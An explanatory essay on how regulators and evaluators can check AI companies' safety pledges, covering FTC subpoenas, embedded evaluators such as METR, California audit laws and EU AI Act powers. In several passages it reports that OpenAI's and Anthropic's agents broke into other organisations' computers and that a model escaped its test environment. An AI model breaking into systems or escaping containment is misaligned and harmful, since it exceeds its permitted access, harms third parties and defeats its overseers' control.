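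The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deception. It generally has to get an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also removed one of the FTC's main ways of recovering consumers' money. Facebook paid no fine when it settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. The risk of an FTC penalty therefore gives a company much more reason to keep its promises once it is under an order.

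The FTC's inquiry into AI companies concerns unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agency sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October, its spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards. Investigators will be able to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify, according to Curi's source. The FTC uses subpoenas to gather evidence, so sending them is not a sign that either company lied.

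Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Florida had already sued, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks and suppressed internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Even if the states win, their cases may provide little evidence of whether OpenAI kept its pledges on catastrophic risk.

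### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started to receive this access. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

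Anthropic is developing three levels of access, which differ considerably in what evaluators can see and publish.

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None announced |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

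SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR has a much stronger position than SecureBio because Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and if the company removes a passage, METR can object in public without revealing what was in it. This makes it harder for Anthropic to hide an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret.

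OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. OpenAI said it was living up to the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible. The accord calls only for an external auditor or evaluator, so the agreements could satisfy it without meeting Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls them a first phase, and may still provide the access Altman promised.

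Both companies choose their own evaluators. A few days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, although a source said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. That rules out the most obvious conflicts, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften criticism. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned in an Associated Press report carried by KSL that such evaluators could come under undue pressure.

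Letting METR in is still better evidence of good faith than signing the accord, because a company with something to hide would risk more by admitting inspectors than by signing. But Anthropic and OpenAI were also trying to repair their reputations after their agents' break-ins, so both had a reason to invite inspectors even if they had not become more careful.

### Audits and auditors

Few lawmakers have required outside inspection. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that included third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, left audits out of SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, but only from 2028, so nobody knows yet how thorough they will be. Anthropic supported that bill, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

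Two California laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An auditor may not have a financial or other interest likely to impair its objectivity, check its own earlier work, or assign to the audit anyone who was responsible for the audited activity at the company during the previous 12 months. Newsom then ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside leading AI companies.

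These rules partly answer Avani Desai's complaint that the accord's signatories had not agreed on what made an auditor independent. They still don't require a developer to hire an independent auditor, but an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm, which should appeal more to companies that expect to pass.

### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on companies that supply general-purpose models. Without needing an invitation, it can demand documents and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate a model itself. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer with yearly sales of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, which is 300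 times California's maximum for one violation.

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In another, the Commission asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. These requests can turn a vague promise to manage risks into specific statements, and a company may be fined if its answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

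In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

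The Commission may not have the power to punish these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies in this case, and that some argue it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the official's interpretation is rejected, the EU's largest fines won't cover some of the conduct that safety pledges are meant to control, because a developer can lose control of a model long before releasing it.

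### Why careful companies might promise less

Suppose a careful company makes ten specific promises and has a 5 per cent chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year. If the risks are independent, it has about a 40 per cent chance of breaking at least one that year. A company that makes a single vague promise has almost no chance of breaking it. If regulators punish only broken promises, they are more likely to punish the careful company.

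A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, similarly objected that the ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exemption should reduce that incentive. Large developers can't stay silent anyway, because SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, though they largely decide what to promise on each.

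There is little evidence so far that SB 53 has weakened frameworks. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in February 2026, the month after the law made such commitments enforceable. The timing fits the theory, but competition explains the change at least as well, and Anthropic had supported the law. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that unclear wording can help a company, but OpenAI had probably written the disputed passage before the law took effect.

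Researchers could test the theory by counting the specific thresholds and duties in frameworks before and after January 2026, then making the same comparison for developers too small for SB 53 to cover in full. The law requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which will help researchers track the changes.

There is more reason to worry about disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly admitted that their agents had attacked other organisations, and both then received subpoenas in Washington and questions from Brussels. Punto Informatico reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for digital technology, also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, but the investigation it describes concerns only OpenAI and Anthropic. That may be because their incidents were more serious, but another developer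 might still conclude that it is safer not to look too closely at what its agents do.

Compulsory reporting gives developers less reason to stay silent about incidents. SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a realised catastrophic risk. An incident in which agents broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify. In October, President Trump's task force announced a broader requirement for the whole industry to report and remedy incidents immediately, according to Curi. Neither rule will help if a developer hasn't noticed the incident.

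### Reservations and other kinds of proof

Honest companies would have less reason to refuse or write vaguely if they could record exactly what they object to. A narrow, public exception makes it easier for them to sign in good conscience without making it easier to sign falsely. The French Assembly lost this advantage when it treated priests who swore with a reservation as if they had refused. The European Commission did better by letting xAI sign one chapter of its code and meet its other duties another way.

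SB 53 treats secrets similarly. A developer may redact its published documents to protect its trade secrets or security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This lets a company with good defences keep the details from thieves. A company could also use redactions to hide that it has no defences, but the original document would be evidence against it if investigators later obtained it.

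California officials can also designate federal incident-reporting rules that are roughly equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow those rules is then treated as complying with California's, and breaking the federal rules counts as a violation of state law. This would help a company that objects to dealing with two governments but not one that wants to hide its incidents.

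A badly written exception would help false signers. If a pledge lets a company skip a safety test whenever testing is "commercially unreasonable", a careless company can sign and decide for itself when the exception applies. Any alternative to the original promise has to require evidence as good as the promise would have produced. It also shouldn't be much more burdensome, or it becomes another way of punishing refusal. The Commission has warned that companies outside its code may face more requests for information, which is fair if officials ask only for what a signatory would already have shown them.

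Officials can ask Meta, which didn't sign the code, for the same risk assessments and test results they expect from signatories. Meta should be able to supply them if it objected only to the code's wording. If it can't, officials will learn something about its conduct that they couldn't have inferred from the missing signature.
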